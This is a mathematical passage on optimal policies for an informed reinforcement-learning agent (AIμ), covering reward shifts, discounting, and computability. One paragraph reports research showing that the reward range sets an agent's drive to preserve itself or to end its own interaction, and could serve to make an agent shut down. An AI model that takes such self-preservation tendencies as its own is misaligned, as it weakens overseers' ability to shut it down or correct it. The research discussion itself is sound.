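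Other changes can affect the ranking even if they preserve the order of the individual rewards. Squaring them turns 0.1, 0.5 and 1 into 0.01, 0.25 and 1. The second agent then needs a ratio above 0.24/0.99, or about 0.24, and the threshold for a geometric rate falls from 0.991 to about 0.984. A designer who uses discount weights must therefore decide how much better one reward is than another, not just which is better.

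In reward-summable environments without weights, rewards can safely be multiplied by a positive constant, but adding even a small positive constant to the reward in every cycle of an endless life makes the total infinite.

### When the interaction can end

Adding a constant can also reverse choices if the interaction may stop. This can happen when μ is a semimeasure and we interpret its missing probability as the agent's chance of death. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, prove that every policy then has the same value as it would if death were a permanent state with a reward of 0 in every cycle. The value formula multiplies each reward by the probability that the agent receives it, so a stopped interaction and an endless series of zeros both contribute nothing.

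In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Cole Wyeth and Hutter give a small example that they call the perilous environment. Action 1 brings a reward of 1 and is safe. Action 2 brings a reward of 2, but with probability 1/2 the interaction stops before the reward arrives. The weights are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, which sum to 1. An agent that always chooses action 1 has a value of 1. An agent that always chooses action 2 receives its reward in cycle k with probability 1/2ᵏ, so its value is

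2 · (1/2 · 1/2 + 1/4 · 1/4 + 1/8 · 1/8 + …) = 2 · 1/3 = 2/3.

The safe action is better. If we subtract 1 from both rewards, action 1 brings 0 and action 2 brings 1. The safe policy has a value of 0 and the dangerous policy has a value of 1/3, so the informed agent chooses the dangerous policy. In general, subtracting c gives values of 1 − c for the safe policy and (2 − c)/3 for the dangerous one.

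| Amount subtracted from each reward | Value of always choosing action 1 | Value of always choosing action 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2/3 |
| 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 0 | 1/3 |
| 3 | −2 | −1/3 |

The ranking reverses because a constant affects a policy's value only in cycles that the agent survives to reach. Subtracting 1 from each reward lowers the safe policy's value by the full weight of 1, but lowers the dangerous policy's value by only 1/3, since the agent seldom survives for long under that policy. If every policy had the same chance of reaching each cycle, the subtraction would lower all their values equally and the ranking would not change.

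Martin and colleagues prove two results about AIμ. If rewards are never negative and some action has a positive value, the agent avoids any action that leads to certain immediate death. If all rewards are negative, it takes such an action whenever one is available. The first result covers only certain death, so an agent with no negative rewards may still accept a high risk of dying, as it does in the perilous environment with rewards of 0 and 1. They describe the reward range as a kind of setting for an agent's drive to preserve itself. They tentatively suggest that designers could use it to make a dangerously capable agent shut itself down, but warn that a suicidal agent would also be a safety risk.

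A designer who wants shifts to be harmless can represent the end as a permanent state with its own reward and shift that reward too. If we subtract 1 from all rewards in the perilous environment and also give the final state a reward of −1, the safe policy has a value of 0 and the dangerous one a value of 1/3 − 2/3 = −1/3, so the gap is still 1/3. The designer then has to decide how bad it is for the interaction to end compared with the other outcomes. A designer who counts the end as zero by convention makes this decision implicitly.

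Wyeth and Hutter question whether missing probability should count as death, since they know of no strong argument that the two tend to coincide. They explore treating it instead as ignorance about what happens next, and assuming the worst continuation that the set of possible rewards allows. If the lowest possible reward is 0, the worst continuation is a reward of 0 forever, and the values are the same as when missing probability counts as death. In the perilous environment the lowest possible reward is 1, so the missing probability adds 2/3 to the value of the dangerous policy and raises it to 4/3, above the safe policy's value of 1. Subtracting 1 from every reward lowers both values by 1, because the worst possible reward shifts too. The dangerous action is therefore best both before and after the shift if missing probability is treated as ignorance, but only after the shift if it is treated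 as death.

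## The optimal policy when the environment is known

Once the designer has chosen discount weights, the value of a policy in the known environment μ is the expected weighted sum of rewards from the first cycle onward. Legg defines the optimal informed agent as a policy that maximizes this value.

To apply the definition, the agent must work out which action to take in each cycle. It cannot compare policies one at a time, because there are infinitely many. But it can separate the current cycle's reward from later rewards, which turns the choice of a whole policy into a series of choices among actions.

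### The recursion over histories

Suppose the agent has history h and is about to begin cycle t. Let S(h) be the expected weighted sum of its rewards from cycle t onward if it follows policy π. Legg derives a recursion for this quantity, which takes three steps:

1. Split the sum into γₜrₜ and the weighted rewards from cycle t + 1 onward.
2. List the ways in which cycle t can go. The agent takes action a with probability π(a | h), and the environment then returns perception x with probability μ(x | h, a).
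3. Once a and x have occurred, the reward rₜ is fixed, because it is part of x. The history is now hax, so the expected weighted sum of the later rewards is S(hax).

Together these steps give

S(h) = Σₐ π(a | h) Σₓ μ(x | h, a) · [γₜrₜ + S(hax)].

Legg works with this undivided sum. Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, divides it by the remaining weight Γₜ to obtain the value V(h). The recursion then reads

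V(h) = Σₐ π(a | h) Σₓ μ(x | h, a) · [(γₜ/Γₜ) · rₜ + (Γₜ₊₁/Γₜ) · V(hax)].

The two fractions add up to 1, since Γₜ = γₜ + Γₜ₊₁. The value of a history is therefore a weighted average of the next reward and the value that follows it. With geometric weights, the fractions are 1 − α and α in every cycle. With quadratic weights, they are 1/(t + 1) and t/(t + 1), so the next reward counts less as t grows.

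So far π could be any policy. Let V*(h) be the highest value that any policy can achieve after history h. What the agent does after one history places no restriction on what it does after another, so a single policy can contain the best continuation for every possible perception. The agent then only has to pick the best current action, and the average over its own actions becomes a maximum:

V*(h) = maxₐ Σₓ μ(x | h, a) · [(γₜ/Γₜ) · rₜ + (Γₜ₊₁/Γₜ) · V*(hax)].

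An optimal agent takes an action that attains this maximum.

### Alternating maxima and averages

The right-hand side still contains V*, but for a history that is one cycle longer. We can replace it with its own formula, which contains V* for a history two cycles longer, and so on. Starting from the first cycle, this leads to

V* = (1/Γ₁) · lim max(a₁) Σ(x₁) max(a₂) Σ(x₂) … max(aₘ) Σ(xₘ) P · (γ₁r₁ + … + γₘrₘ).

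Here max(a₁) is the maximum over the first action, Σ(x₁) is the sum over the perceptions that may follow it, and P is the product of the probabilities μ gives to the m perceptions. The limit takes m to infinity. Stopping at a finite m changes the value by at most Γₘ₊₁/Γ₁, because no later reward exceeds 1. This bound is αᵐ for geometric weights and 1/(m + 1) for quadratic weights.

Legg describes the calculation as in effect a brute force search through all possible futures. The agent weights the environment's responses by their probabilities and assumes that its own later actions will be the best available. In the two-coins game, three guesses and three possible counts of heads give nine branches per cycle, or about 3.5 billion after ten cycles. That game has an easier solution, but the formula also covers environments that offer no shortcut.

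The unfolded formula is safe only if the probabilities in μ sum to one. It multiplies the whole sum of rewards by the probability of all m perceptions, so if μ is a semimeasure, a reward in an early cycle counts only in proportion to the probability that the interaction continues to cycle m. Leike gives an example with two actions. One brings a reward of 1, after which the interaction ends, and the other brings a tiny reward ε, after which the interaction continues forever without further reward. An agent that uses the unfolded formula takes the tiny reward, because the history with the reward of 1 ends and so contributes nothing in the limit. The recursion weights each reward only by the probability of receiving it, so it correctly ranks the reward of 1 higher. Leike's own reason for preferring the recursion is that optimal policies can be harder to compute under the unfolded formula if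 μ is a semimeasure. From here on, the probabilities in μ sum to one unless stated otherwise, so the two formulas agree.

### Comparison with the Bellman equation for states

Researchers in control theory, finance and reinforcement learning know the recursion as the Bellman equation. They usually write it for a Markov decision process, where a state s takes the place of the history. With geometric weights it becomes

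V*(s) = maxₐ Σ P(s′, r | s, a) · [(1 − α) · r + α · V*(s′)],

where the sum runs over the possible next states s′ and rewards r.

The equation is much easier to solve with states than with histories, because states recur and the same unknown values appear on both sides. Legg's ring-shaped board has 20 cells, so it gives 20 equations with 20 unknowns. The two-coins game needs only one state, and its equation is V* = (1 − α) · 1/2 + α · V*, which gives V* = 1/2.

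A history never recurs, so the equation for h contains only the values of longer histories, whose equations contain the values of still longer ones. No finite set of these equations can therefore be solved on its own. But distant cycles carry little weight, so a calculation that stops at a late enough cycle is nearly right. Legg accepts this limitation because he wants a definition that places no restriction on how the environment depends on the past.

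If the weights are not geometric, the state of a Markov environment is not enough to determine the value. With quadratic weights, for example, the fractions in the recursion change from cycle to cycle, so the value also depends on the agent's age.

### A tree with two cycles

In a small example of the calculation, the agent has two actions, "safe" and "probe", and only the first two cycles carry any weight. Safe always gives a reward of 0.5. The first probe gives 0.1 and, with probability 0.9, opens a better option. The agent can see whether the option has opened. Probing in the second cycle gives 1 if the option is open and 0.1 otherwise.

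The agent works backwards from the second cycle, where it only has to compare two immediate rewards.

| First action | Observation | Best second action | Rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Nothing has opened | Safe | 0.5, then 0.5 |
| Probe | Open (probability 0.9) | Probe | 0.1, then 1 |
| Probe | Not open (probability 0.1) | Safe | 0.1, then 0.5 |

After a first probe, the expected reward in the second cycle is 0.9 · 1 + 0.1 · 0.5 = 0.95. The weighted sums for the two first actions are therefore

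safe: 0.5γ₁ + 0.5γ₂

probe: 0.1γ₁ + 0.95γ₂.

Probing gives up 0.4 in the first cycle to gain 0.45 in the second. It is better exactly when 0.45γ₂ > 0.4γ₁, that is, when γ₂/γ₁ > 8/9.

| γ₂/γ₁ | Value of starting with safe | Value of starting with probe | Best first action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.525 | Probe |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.503 | Probe |
| 8/9 | 0.5 | 0.5 | Either |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.478 | Safe |
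| 1/3 | 0.5 | 0.313 | Safe |

The ratio of the second weight to the first is 0.9 under geometric discounting with rate 0.9, and 1/3 under quadratic discounting. Two informed agents can therefore both know μ completely and act optimally, yet choose different actions in the first cycle.

The tree also shows why the maxima and averages have to alternate. With weights of 1 in both cycles, the optimal expected total is 1.05. If the agent had to commit to both actions in advance, all the maxima would move to the front of the formula. Its best plan would then be to probe twice, for an expected total of 0.1 + 0.9 · 1 + 0.1 · 0.1 = 1.01. If all the averages came first, the agent would know before acting whether a probe would succeed. It would probe if so and play safe if not, for an expected total of 0.9 · 1.1 + 0.1 · 1 = 1.09. Only the alternating order fits the informed agent, which sees each perception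 before its next action but not before its current one.

### Optimal from the start, or after every history

When the ratio is 0.8, the best first action is safe, so an optimal agent never reaches the history in which it has probed and found the option open. Two policies can both choose safe first and then safe again, but differ in what they prescribe after that history. One takes the reward of 1, while the other takes only 0.5. Both have the highest possible value at the start, 0.5, so both count as optimal if we look only at the value from the first cycle.

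Leike uses a stricter definition, under which a policy is optimal only if it achieves the highest possible value after every history. This excludes the foolish policy. The definition includes histories that the agent's own choices rule out and histories containing a perception to which μ gives probability zero. Legg defines the optimal agent by its value at the start of the interaction, but the formula he derives for its actions gives a best action after every history, so an agent that follows the formula also meets Leike's definition.

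The difference between a policy that is optimal after every history and one that is optimal only from the start has no effect as long as the agent carries out its policy without fault. It matters if, say, an operator chooses the first action, or a motor fails and the agent probes by accident. The first policy then recovers as well as possible, while the second may do anything.

A policy that is optimal from the start is also optimal at every history it reaches with positive probability, as long as the remaining weight Γₜ is positive. Suppose a policy reaches some history with probability p > 0, and its value there is lower than the best possible by g > 0. Switching to optimal behaviour from that history onward would raise its value at the start by p · g · Γₜ/Γ₁, so the original policy was not optimal.

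Leike points out that the same reasoning fails for policies that are only nearly optimal. In the tree with equal weights, the plan to probe twice has a value of 0.505, which is 0.02 below the optimum. But if the first probe fails, the plan leaves the agent with 0.1 when it could have 0.5. The loss measured from the start is small only because the first probe is unlikely to fail.

### Ties and deterministic policies

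Several actions may tie for the maximum value. At a ratio of exactly 8/9, safe and probe both have a value of 0.5. In the example with the two doors, every action is equally good once the agent has gone through the door that leads to no rewards. Legg and Leike both let the agent break such ties arbitrarily, since the choice doesn't affect the value. In the tree, however, the choice does determine whether the agent's rewards are certain or depend on chance.

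An agent may also choose at random between tied actions, but it never needs to. The value of a randomized choice is an average of the values of its actions, so it cannot exceed the largest of them. If a randomized policy is optimal, every action it gives positive probability must therefore be optimal. Choosing one of these actions with certainty after each history gives a deterministic policy with the same value. A fixed order of preference among the actions, such as "safe before probe", can settle all ties.

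### Why a best policy exists

There is a "highest value that any policy can achieve" only if some policy achieves it. Policies could instead have values that approach a limit without any policy reaching it. Leike lists three assumptions that together rule this out: the sets of actions and perceptions are finite, rewards lie between fixed bounds, and the discount weights have a finite sum. Under these assumptions, every environment has a deterministic optimal policy, a result Leike takes from work by Lattimore and Hutter.

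The proof by Lattimore and Hutter starts by defining a distance between policies. Two deterministic policies are close if the first cycle in which they could act differently is late. Two facts then do the work:

- There are only finitely many ways to behave in the first n cycles. In the two-cycle tree, for example, there are two first actions and three histories that may follow them, so there are 2 · 2³ = 16 deterministic policies.
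- Policies that agree throughout the first n cycles have nearly the same value, because they can differ only in rewards that together carry the weight Γₙ₊₁.

The set of policies is compact and value is a continuous function on it, so some policy attains the maximum value.

We can also follow the argument without these terms. Take an infinite list of policies whose values approach the upper limit. Since there are only finitely many possible first actions, infinitely many policies on the list share one of them, and we discard the rest. Of those that remain, infinitely many also agree on how to act in the second cycle after every history, and we discard the others. Repeating this for each later cycle defines a new policy. For every n, the new policy agrees through cycle n with policies arbitrarily far down the list, so its value falls short of the upper limit by at most Γₙ₊₁/Γ₁. This bound shrinks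 to zero as n grows, so the new policy attains the limit.

This establishes optimality from the start. A policy that always takes an action attaining the maximum in the recursion is optimal after every history. Such an action exists because there are finitely many actions. The policy's value can differ from V* by at most the weight of the cycles beyond any chosen point, and this weight shrinks to zero as the point moves later, so the two values are equal.

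The set of actions is assumed to be finite because otherwise there might be no best action, even in a single cycle. This would happen if the nth action brought a reward of 1 − 1/n. Lattimore and Hutter expect that without finiteness one would have to settle for policies within some small ε of the optimum. Leike regards finite sets as natural because they mean that the agent receives and sends only a finite amount of information in each cycle. Rewards are assumed to be bounded because otherwise their weighted sum could be infinite, as it would be if cycle k had a weight of 2⁻ᵏ and a reward of 2ᵏ.

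### An environment in which the agent always waits

Dropping the assumption that the weights have a finite sum leads to a subtler failure. In a variant of the earlier example, a button gives a larger reward the later the agent presses it, but it gives a reward only once. In each cycle the agent can wait or press the button. The first press, in cycle k, gives a reward of (k − 1)/k, and all other rewards are 0.

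Without discounting, no best policy exists, for the same reason as before: acting in a later cycle always brings more reward, but waiting for ever brings none. Randomizing the time does not help, since the expected reward is still below 1 and acting in some later cycle brings more. Every total is finite in this environment, so the problem is not one of comparing infinite sums. The agent can get as close to 1 as it likes, for instance within 0.01 by acting in cycle 100, but it cannot reach 1.

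Giving the agent a finite lifetime and then letting the lifetime grow does not solve the problem. With a lifetime of m cycles, the best policy is to wait until cycle m and act then, for a total of (m − 1)/m. These totals approach 1 as m grows. But the agent waits in any given cycle k once m exceeds k, so the best policies approach the policy of always waiting, which earns 0.

The existence proof fails here because value is no longer continuous. "Act in cycle 1,000" and "never act" agree for 999 cycles, but their total rewards are 0.999 and 0. With summable weights, a reward that late could change the total only slightly. A designer who replaces the weighted sum with another function of the reward sequence needs a comparable continuity condition.

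The example also shows that one condition in the existence theorem is too weak. Lattimore and Hutter state the theorem for some weights with an infinite sum too, provided that the expected weighted reward still to come shrinks to zero under each policy. The undiscounted waiting environment has no best policy, but it meets this condition, because a policy that acts in cycle k receives no reward afterwards and a policy that never acts receives none at all. The theorem would hold if the expected weighted reward still to come shrank to zero at a common rate for all policies, which is always the case when the weights are summable and the rewards are bounded.

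Discounting restores a best policy. With geometric weights, acting in cycle k has a weighted reward of αᵏ(k − 1)/k. For α = 0.9 this gives:

| Cycle in which the agent acts | Reward | Weight | Weighted reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.500 | 0.810 | 0.405 |
| 3 | 0.667 | 0.729 | 0.486 |
| 4 | 0.750 | 0.656 | 0.492 |
| 5 | 0.800 | 0.590 | 0.472 |
| 6 | 0.833 | 0.531 | 0.443 |

Cycle 4 is best. In general, waiting from cycle k to cycle k + 1 is better if α · k/(k + 1) is greater than (k − 1)/k, which simplifies to α > 1 − 1/k². When α is 0.99, the two sides are equal at k = 10, so cycles 10 and 11 tie for best. When α is 0.999, cycle 32 is best. With quadratic weights, cycle 2 is best. The optimal delay grows without bound as α approaches 1, and nothing in the environment itself is a reason to stop at one delay rather than another.

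Lattimore and Hutter analyse a similar environment, in which rewards of 1/2, 2/3 and so on are available from the first cycle. They too find that an agent with geometric weights acts after a finite delay. By contrast, an agent whose short horizon moves forward with it postpones acting for ever.

### Computing the optimal policy

Finding a good policy for a known environment is called planning. Leike observes that in planning the optimal policy is mathematically clear, and the difficulty is finding a reasonable solution with limited computation. One can also ask whether the computation is possible at all, before asking how long it takes.

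Suppose that μ and the discount weights are computable, meaning that a program can calculate each probability and weight to any desired precision. Leike proves that for every ε greater than zero, a program can compute a policy whose value is always within ε of the optimum. The program looks ahead until at most a fraction ε/2 of the remaining discount weight lies beyond that point. This leaves a finite tree, which it evaluates by taking maxima and averages from the last cycle back to the first, as in the two-cycle example. It calculates precisely enough to keep the total error small, then chooses the action with the highest computed value.

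The result concerns what is possible in principle. With a geometric rate of 0.99 and ε = 0.1, the program must look 299 cycles ahead. Even with two actions and two perceptions, the tree then has about 10¹⁸⁰ branches. Planning is far easier for a Markov decision process with a modest number of states, because branches that lead to the same state can share one calculation. According to earlier results that Leike cites, planning in such processes takes time polynomial in the size of the problem.

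Ties are a further difficulty for exact optimality. By approximating two values more and more precisely, a program can eventually detect any difference between them, but it can never confirm that they are equal. A program that waits to find out which value is larger will therefore run forever if they are tied.

Either action is optimal in a tie, but the program cannot rely on guessing, because it cannot distinguish a tie from a very small difference, where only one action is right. For example, an environment's early observations might spell out the text of a computer program, after which the agent chooses between two bets. The first bet wins with probability 1/2. The second also wins with probability 1/2 if the observed program never halts. If that program halts after t steps, the second bet wins with probability 1/2 + 2⁻ᵗ if the output is 1, and 1/2 − 2⁻ᵗ if the output is 0.

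All these probabilities are computable, because running the program for n steps determines them to within 2⁻ⁿ. But an exactly optimal agent must choose correctly for every program that halts. If the agent's choices were computable, we could write a program that computes the agent's choice for that same program and then outputs whichever answer makes the choice wrong. So no computable policy is exactly optimal in this environment, although a policy that ignores tiny differences loses almost nothing.

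Leike proves that AIμ is still limit computable under the same assumptions. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein explain limit computation as an anytime algorithm in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016). One can stop such an algorithm at any moment to get a preliminary answer. The answer is close to correct if the algorithm has run for long enough, but an observer can't tell whether it has.

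For AIμ, such an algorithm can estimate the value of each action to within 1/n at stage n. It keeps every action whose estimate is within 2/n of the highest, and selects from these by a fixed order of preference. Optimal actions always remain, and every inferior action eventually drops out for good, so from some stage onward the selected action is optimal and no longer changes.

Optimal policies are harder to compute if μ is a semimeasure and a program can only approach its probabilities from below, without knowing how much is still missing. Leike shows that for some environments of this kind, no ordinary program can compute even a nearly optimal policy, although a limit computable one always exists. Leike also constructs one such environment in which the exactly optimal policy, with ties broken by a fixed rule, is not even limit computable.

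## Plans that change as time passes

An agent chooses again in every cycle, so at every age it needs a ranking of possible future reward sequences. For the optimal policies described so far, a single list of weights determines all these rankings. An agent that weighs rewards differently at different ages may abandon a plan even though nothing unexpected has happened.

An agent can change its action without changing its plan. In the guessing game with the lot, the informed agent switches from "two" to "one" after the first tail, but it planned to do so from the start.

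### A preference that reverses

Many people would rather have 110 dollars in 31 days than 100 dollars in 30 days. But 30 days later, as Lattimore and Hutter point out, the same people would rather have 100 dollars immediately than 110 dollars the next day.

Economists often model such behaviour with hyperbolic weights, which reproduce the reversal. In a simple version, a payment n days away has the weight 1/(1 + n). At first, the 110 dollars count as 110/32, or about 3.44, and the 100 dollars as 100/31, or about 3.23. Thirty days later, the 100 dollars count in full and the 110 dollars as only 55. The two payments count equally when the smaller one is nine days away, since 100/10 = 110/11.

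Hyperbolic weights depend on how far in the future a payment is, so the weight of any given date changes every day. Calendar weights are fixed for each date. Suppose we number the days from 1 and give day t the calendar weight 1/t. On day 1 these weights are the same as the hyperbolic ones, but only the hyperbolic weights lead to a reversal.

| Day of the choice | 100 dollars, sliding | 110 dollars, sliding | 100 dollars, calendar | 110 dollars, calendar |
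|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.23 | 3.44 | 3.23 | 3.44 |
| 22 | 10 | 10 | 3.23 | 3.44 |
| 31 | 100 | 55 | 3.23 | 3.44 |

Geometric discounting doesn't cause a reversal, even when the weights are always measured from the current day. Each extra day of delay multiplies a payment's weight by α, so a person always prefers 110 dollars to 100 dollars a day earlier if α is above 10/11, and never does if α is below it.

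### Which weights keep plans stable

Let wₖ(t) be the weight that an agent about to begin cycle k gives to the reward in cycle t. In *General Time Consistent Discounting*, Lattimore and Hutter (2013) call a scheme of weights time consistent if, in every environment, the same policies are optimal at every age. The definition has to cover every environment because unstable weights do no harm in easy ones. In the two-coins game with fair coins, for example, "one" is a best guess under any weights.

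They prove that a scheme is time consistent exactly when, for each age k, there is a positive constant cₖ such that

wₖ(t) = cₖ · w₁(t) for every cycle t from k onward.

The agent must always use its original weights for the remaining cycles, except that it may multiply them all by the same number.

One half of the proof is that multiplying all the weights by a positive constant multiplies every policy's weighted sum by that constant, so the same policies remain optimal.

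For the other half, suppose the weights at age k are not a rescaling of the first weights. If all the weights are positive, there are two cycles t₁ < t₂, neither earlier than k, for which the ratio of the later weight to the earlier one differs between age 1 and age k. Suppose the agent chooses in cycle k between a reward of r in cycle t₁ and a reward of 1 in cycle t₂, with no other rewards. At either age, it prefers the later reward when the ratio at that age is greater than r, so if r lies between the two ratios, its original plan and its eventual choice differ. (If r is greater than 1, dividing both rewards by r brings them back into the permitted range.) A weight that is positive at one age and zero at another also breaks consistency, because the agent cares about that cycle's reward at one age but not at the other.

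The choice between 100 and 110 dollars is an example of this construction. With hyperbolic weights, the ratio of day 32's weight to day 31's is 31/32 on day 1 and 1/2 on day 31, and 100/110 lies between these two values.

The theorem also shows which sliding weights are stable. Let v₀, v₁, v₂ and so on be the weights for delays of 0, 1, 2 and more cycles. In cycle 1, the rewards of cycles 2, 3 and 4 have weights v₁, v₂ and v₃. In cycle 2, the same rewards have weights v₀, v₁ and v₂. For one list to be a rescaling of the other, there must be a constant c with

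v₀ = c · v₁, v₁ = c · v₂, v₂ = c · v₃,

and so on. Each further cycle of delay therefore divides the weight by c, which makes the weights geometric with rate α = 1/c. Their sum is finite if α is below 1. Lattimore and Hutter credit this result to Robert Strotz, who proved it in 1955 for continuous time.

Among sliding weights, only geometric discounting with a constant rate is time consistent. *Markov Decision Processes with Time-Varying Geometric Discounting* cites Strotz for this claim without the restriction to sliding weights. But any list of calendar weights is time consistent, because the agent never changes it, and every time-consistent scheme is equivalent to such a list.

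Power weights can therefore make an agent more farsighted as it ages without changing its plans, provided they are calendar weights. With quadratic weights, an agent in cycle k values the next cycle's reward k/(k + 2) times as much as the present reward. This fraction is 1/3 in cycle 1 and about 0.98 in cycle 100. But even in cycle 1, the agent already values the reward of cycle 101 about 0.98 times as much as that of cycle 100, so it has no reason to change its mind later.

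Such an agent has to keep track of its age. If a restart in cycle 100 sets its cycle count back to 1, the agent again rejects the 90-cycle search it had become willing to accept.

Changing a geometric rate as the agent ages, unlike using power weights, changes how the agent compares cycles it has already included in its plans. Suppose an agent with a rate of 0.992 begins the 90 lean cycles, and its rate falls to 0.99 five cycles later. The remaining search lasts 85 cycles, and 0.99⁸⁵ is about 0.43, which is below the threshold of 4/9. If the agent can still return to a reward of 0.5 per cycle, it does so, having earned 0.1 instead of 0.5 in each of five cycles without gaining anything in return.

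### An agent that waits for ever

A constant horizon produces a much worse result. An agent with a horizon of H cycles gives weight 1 to rewards in the current cycle and the next H − 1, and ignores later ones. Lattimore and Hutter place such an agent, with H = 2, in the postponement environment, where it can collect only one reward, of 1/2 in cycle 1, 2/3 in cycle 2, 3/4 in cycle 3, and so on.

In cycle 1, the agent can have 1/2 now or 2/3 in cycle 2, so it waits. In cycle 2, it compares 2/3 now with 3/4 in cycle 3 and waits again. The next reward is always larger, so the agent never collects anything.

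A longer horizon does not help, because an agent that looks a million cycles ahead always plans to collect in the last cycle it can see. That cycle shifts one later with every cycle that passes, so the agent never collects. An agent with a horizon of one cycle does better because it takes the reward of 1/2 immediately.

Programs for games such as chess often look a fixed number of moves ahead, and Hutter warns that this can make an agent keep changing its plan. Lattimore and Hutter think that serious problems are rare in practice because most strategic games don't reward the kind of postponement that causes them.

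### The cost of nearly consistent weights

Rounding errors can make even geometric weights slightly inconsistent. Lattimore and Hutter prove a limit on the resulting loss. They measure it by the agent's first weights, as the difference between the highest weighted sum the agent could have achieved and the one it achieves by following its current weights in each cycle. The limit is

loss ≤ ε + Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δ_T₋₁.

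Here Δₖ is the total change in the weights between ages k and k + 1, the sum of |wₖ(t) − wₖ₊₁(t)| over all cycles t from k + 1 onward. T is the first cycle from which, under every policy, the expected rewards still to come are worth at most ε when measured by the first weights.

In cycle k + 1, the agent replaces the rest of its old plan with one that is at least as good by its new weights. By its old weights, the replacement may be worse by at most Δₖ, since no expected reward changes by more than 1. The limit follows because these losses add up over successive ages, and whatever the agent does from cycle T onward can add at most ε.

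Lattimore and Hutter apply the result to an agent that uses calendar weights but can look only N cycles ahead. Between ages k and k + 1, the only change is that the agent can also see cycle k + N. The loss is therefore at most the total weight of cycles N + 1 to 2N. If the weights sum to 1 and N is 50, this bound is about 0.005 for geometric weights with a rate of 0.9 and about 0.010 for quadratic weights. For any summable weights, the bound shrinks to zero as N grows.

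The formula is less useful when the weights change a lot. For the agent that waits for ever with a horizon of two cycles, it gives a limit of 2, while the actual loss measured by the first weights is 2/3. The limit also depends on the scale of the weights at each age, even though that scale has no effect on behaviour. For example, geometric weights written as 1, α, α², ... at every age give a positive limit, although the agent never changes its plans. We should therefore rescale the weights at each age to match the first weights as closely as possible before applying the formula.

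This limit can't be made much smaller in general. Lattimore and Hutter construct cases in which the loss comes as close as we like to the total change in the weights. In these cases, the agent gives no weight to the current cycle's reward. It can turn onto a high-reward path at any time, but it always prefers to turn one cycle later, when the path gives slightly more reward.

### Commitment and the game among successive selves

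An agent that foresees its own changes of mind may be able to prevent them. Lattimore and Hutter give the example of a recovering alcoholic who becomes shortsighted in the evenings and therefore pours the alcohol away in the morning. In the two-payment example, a person with hyperbolic weights would pay up to 21 cents on day 1 to make the choice of 110 dollars binding, because by that day's weights it is worth 3.44 − 3.23 = 0.21 dollars more.

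An agent can commit to a plan only if the environment offers an action that removes later options. Without one, the agent can still take its future behaviour into account. Lattimore and Hutter model this as a game with one player for each cycle. The player for cycle k chooses only that cycle's action, but judges the whole reward sequence by the weights wₖ.

In their example, the agent can take a reward of 4 in cycle 1 and nothing afterwards. Otherwise it receives 1 in cycle 1 and then chooses either 3 in cycle 2 and 0 in cycle 3, or 1 in cycle 2 and 3 in cycle 3. (Dividing all these rewards by 4 would bring them into the usual range.) At first, the agent gives the three cycles weights of 2, 1 and 2. In cycle 2, it gives cycles 2 and 3 weights of 3 and 1.

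Under the first weights, the best sequence is 1, 1, 3, with a weighted sum of 9. But in cycle 2 the agent would take 3 followed by 0, which is worth 9 under its new weights, rather than 1 followed by 3, which is worth 6. How well it does under its first weights depends on how it deals with this change.

| The agent's approach | Rewards received | Weighted sum by the first weights |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the coming change | 1, 3, 0 | 5 |
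| Foresees the change but cannot commit | 4, 0, 0 | 8 |
| Commits to its original plan | 1, 1, 3 | 9 |

An agent that foresees the change reasons backwards from its last choice. The resulting policy is a subgame perfect equilibrium, which means that after every history, no player would gain, by its own weights, from changing only its own action.

Backward reasoning starts from the last cycle, and endless environments have none, but Lattimore and Hutter prove that an equilibrium exists there too. They cut off all rewards after cycle n, find an equilibrium of the shortened game, and repeat this for ever larger n. As in the existence proof for optimal policies, some of these policies converge to a limiting policy. No player can gain by deviating from it, because rewards far in the future matter too little.

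The proof makes the same assumptions as Lattimore and Hutter's earlier theorem on optimal policies, except that, under each age's weights, the expected reward still to come must shrink to zero at a common rate for all policies. This change also repairs the flaw in the earlier theorem.

Equilibrium does not always determine what the agent should do, because there can be more than one. In the postponement environment, an agent with a horizon of two cycles has exactly two equilibria. In the first, it is willing to collect in odd-numbered cycles and waits in even-numbered ones. In the second, it does the reverse. The agent collects 1/2 in cycle 1 under the first equilibrium and 2/3 in cycle 2 under the second.

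Lattimore and Hutter suggest that the first player can choose the even-numbered rule, since it moves first and prefers 2/3. However, the second player could use the same argument to switch to the odd-numbered rule and collect 3/4 in cycle 3. If every player may choose the equilibrium again, the agent still waits forever. Lattimore and Hutter count the difficulty of choosing among equilibria as another reason to use time-consistent weights, which give all the players the same preferences and so make the game unnecessary.

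They also show that no single list of weights can reproduce every equilibrium. In the example with the reward of 4, suppose the tempting reward in cycle 2 is 1 instead of 3. In cycle 2 the agent would then choose 1 followed by 3, so in cycle 1 it can pass up the 4 and get the sequence it prefers, 1, 1, 3. When the tempting reward is 3, it chooses 4, 0, 0. Both sequences are possible in both versions, so an agent with one fixed ordering could not strictly prefer a different one in each. To follow an equilibrium, the agent must also know exactly what weights it will use at every later age.

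### An experiment with the informed agent

Lamont, Aslanides and colleagues (2017) tested several kinds of weights on a simulated informed agent, AIμ, in *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AIµ Implementation*. They used AIμ because it knows its environment, so learning could not explain any change in its behaviour.

In each cycle, the agent could take a reward of 4 or take a step toward a reward of 1,000. The first five steps gave no reward, and the sixth gave the 1,000. Taking the small reward sent the agent back to the start. Over 200 cycles, always taking the small reward earned 792, and always pursuing the large one earned 33,000.

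The agent planned with Monte Carlo tree search, which estimates the value of actions by simulating a sample of possible futures. For geometric and hyperbolic weights, the search ran 10,000 simulations per decision and looked 10 cycles ahead. For power weights, it ran 100,000 simulations, looked 7 cycles ahead and used 0.001 instead of 0.01 for the setting that encourages it to try less promising actions. Without these changes, the search would have behaved erratically because power weights become small as time passes.

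They read the agent's plan from the search tree in each cycle and counted an action as inconsistent if it differed from what the previous cycle's plan prescribed. The results were as follows:

- With geometric weights, the agent took only small rewards at rates up to 0.4 and pursued the large reward at rates of 0.6 and above. At 0.5 it alternated erratically. The researchers found no inconsistent actions.
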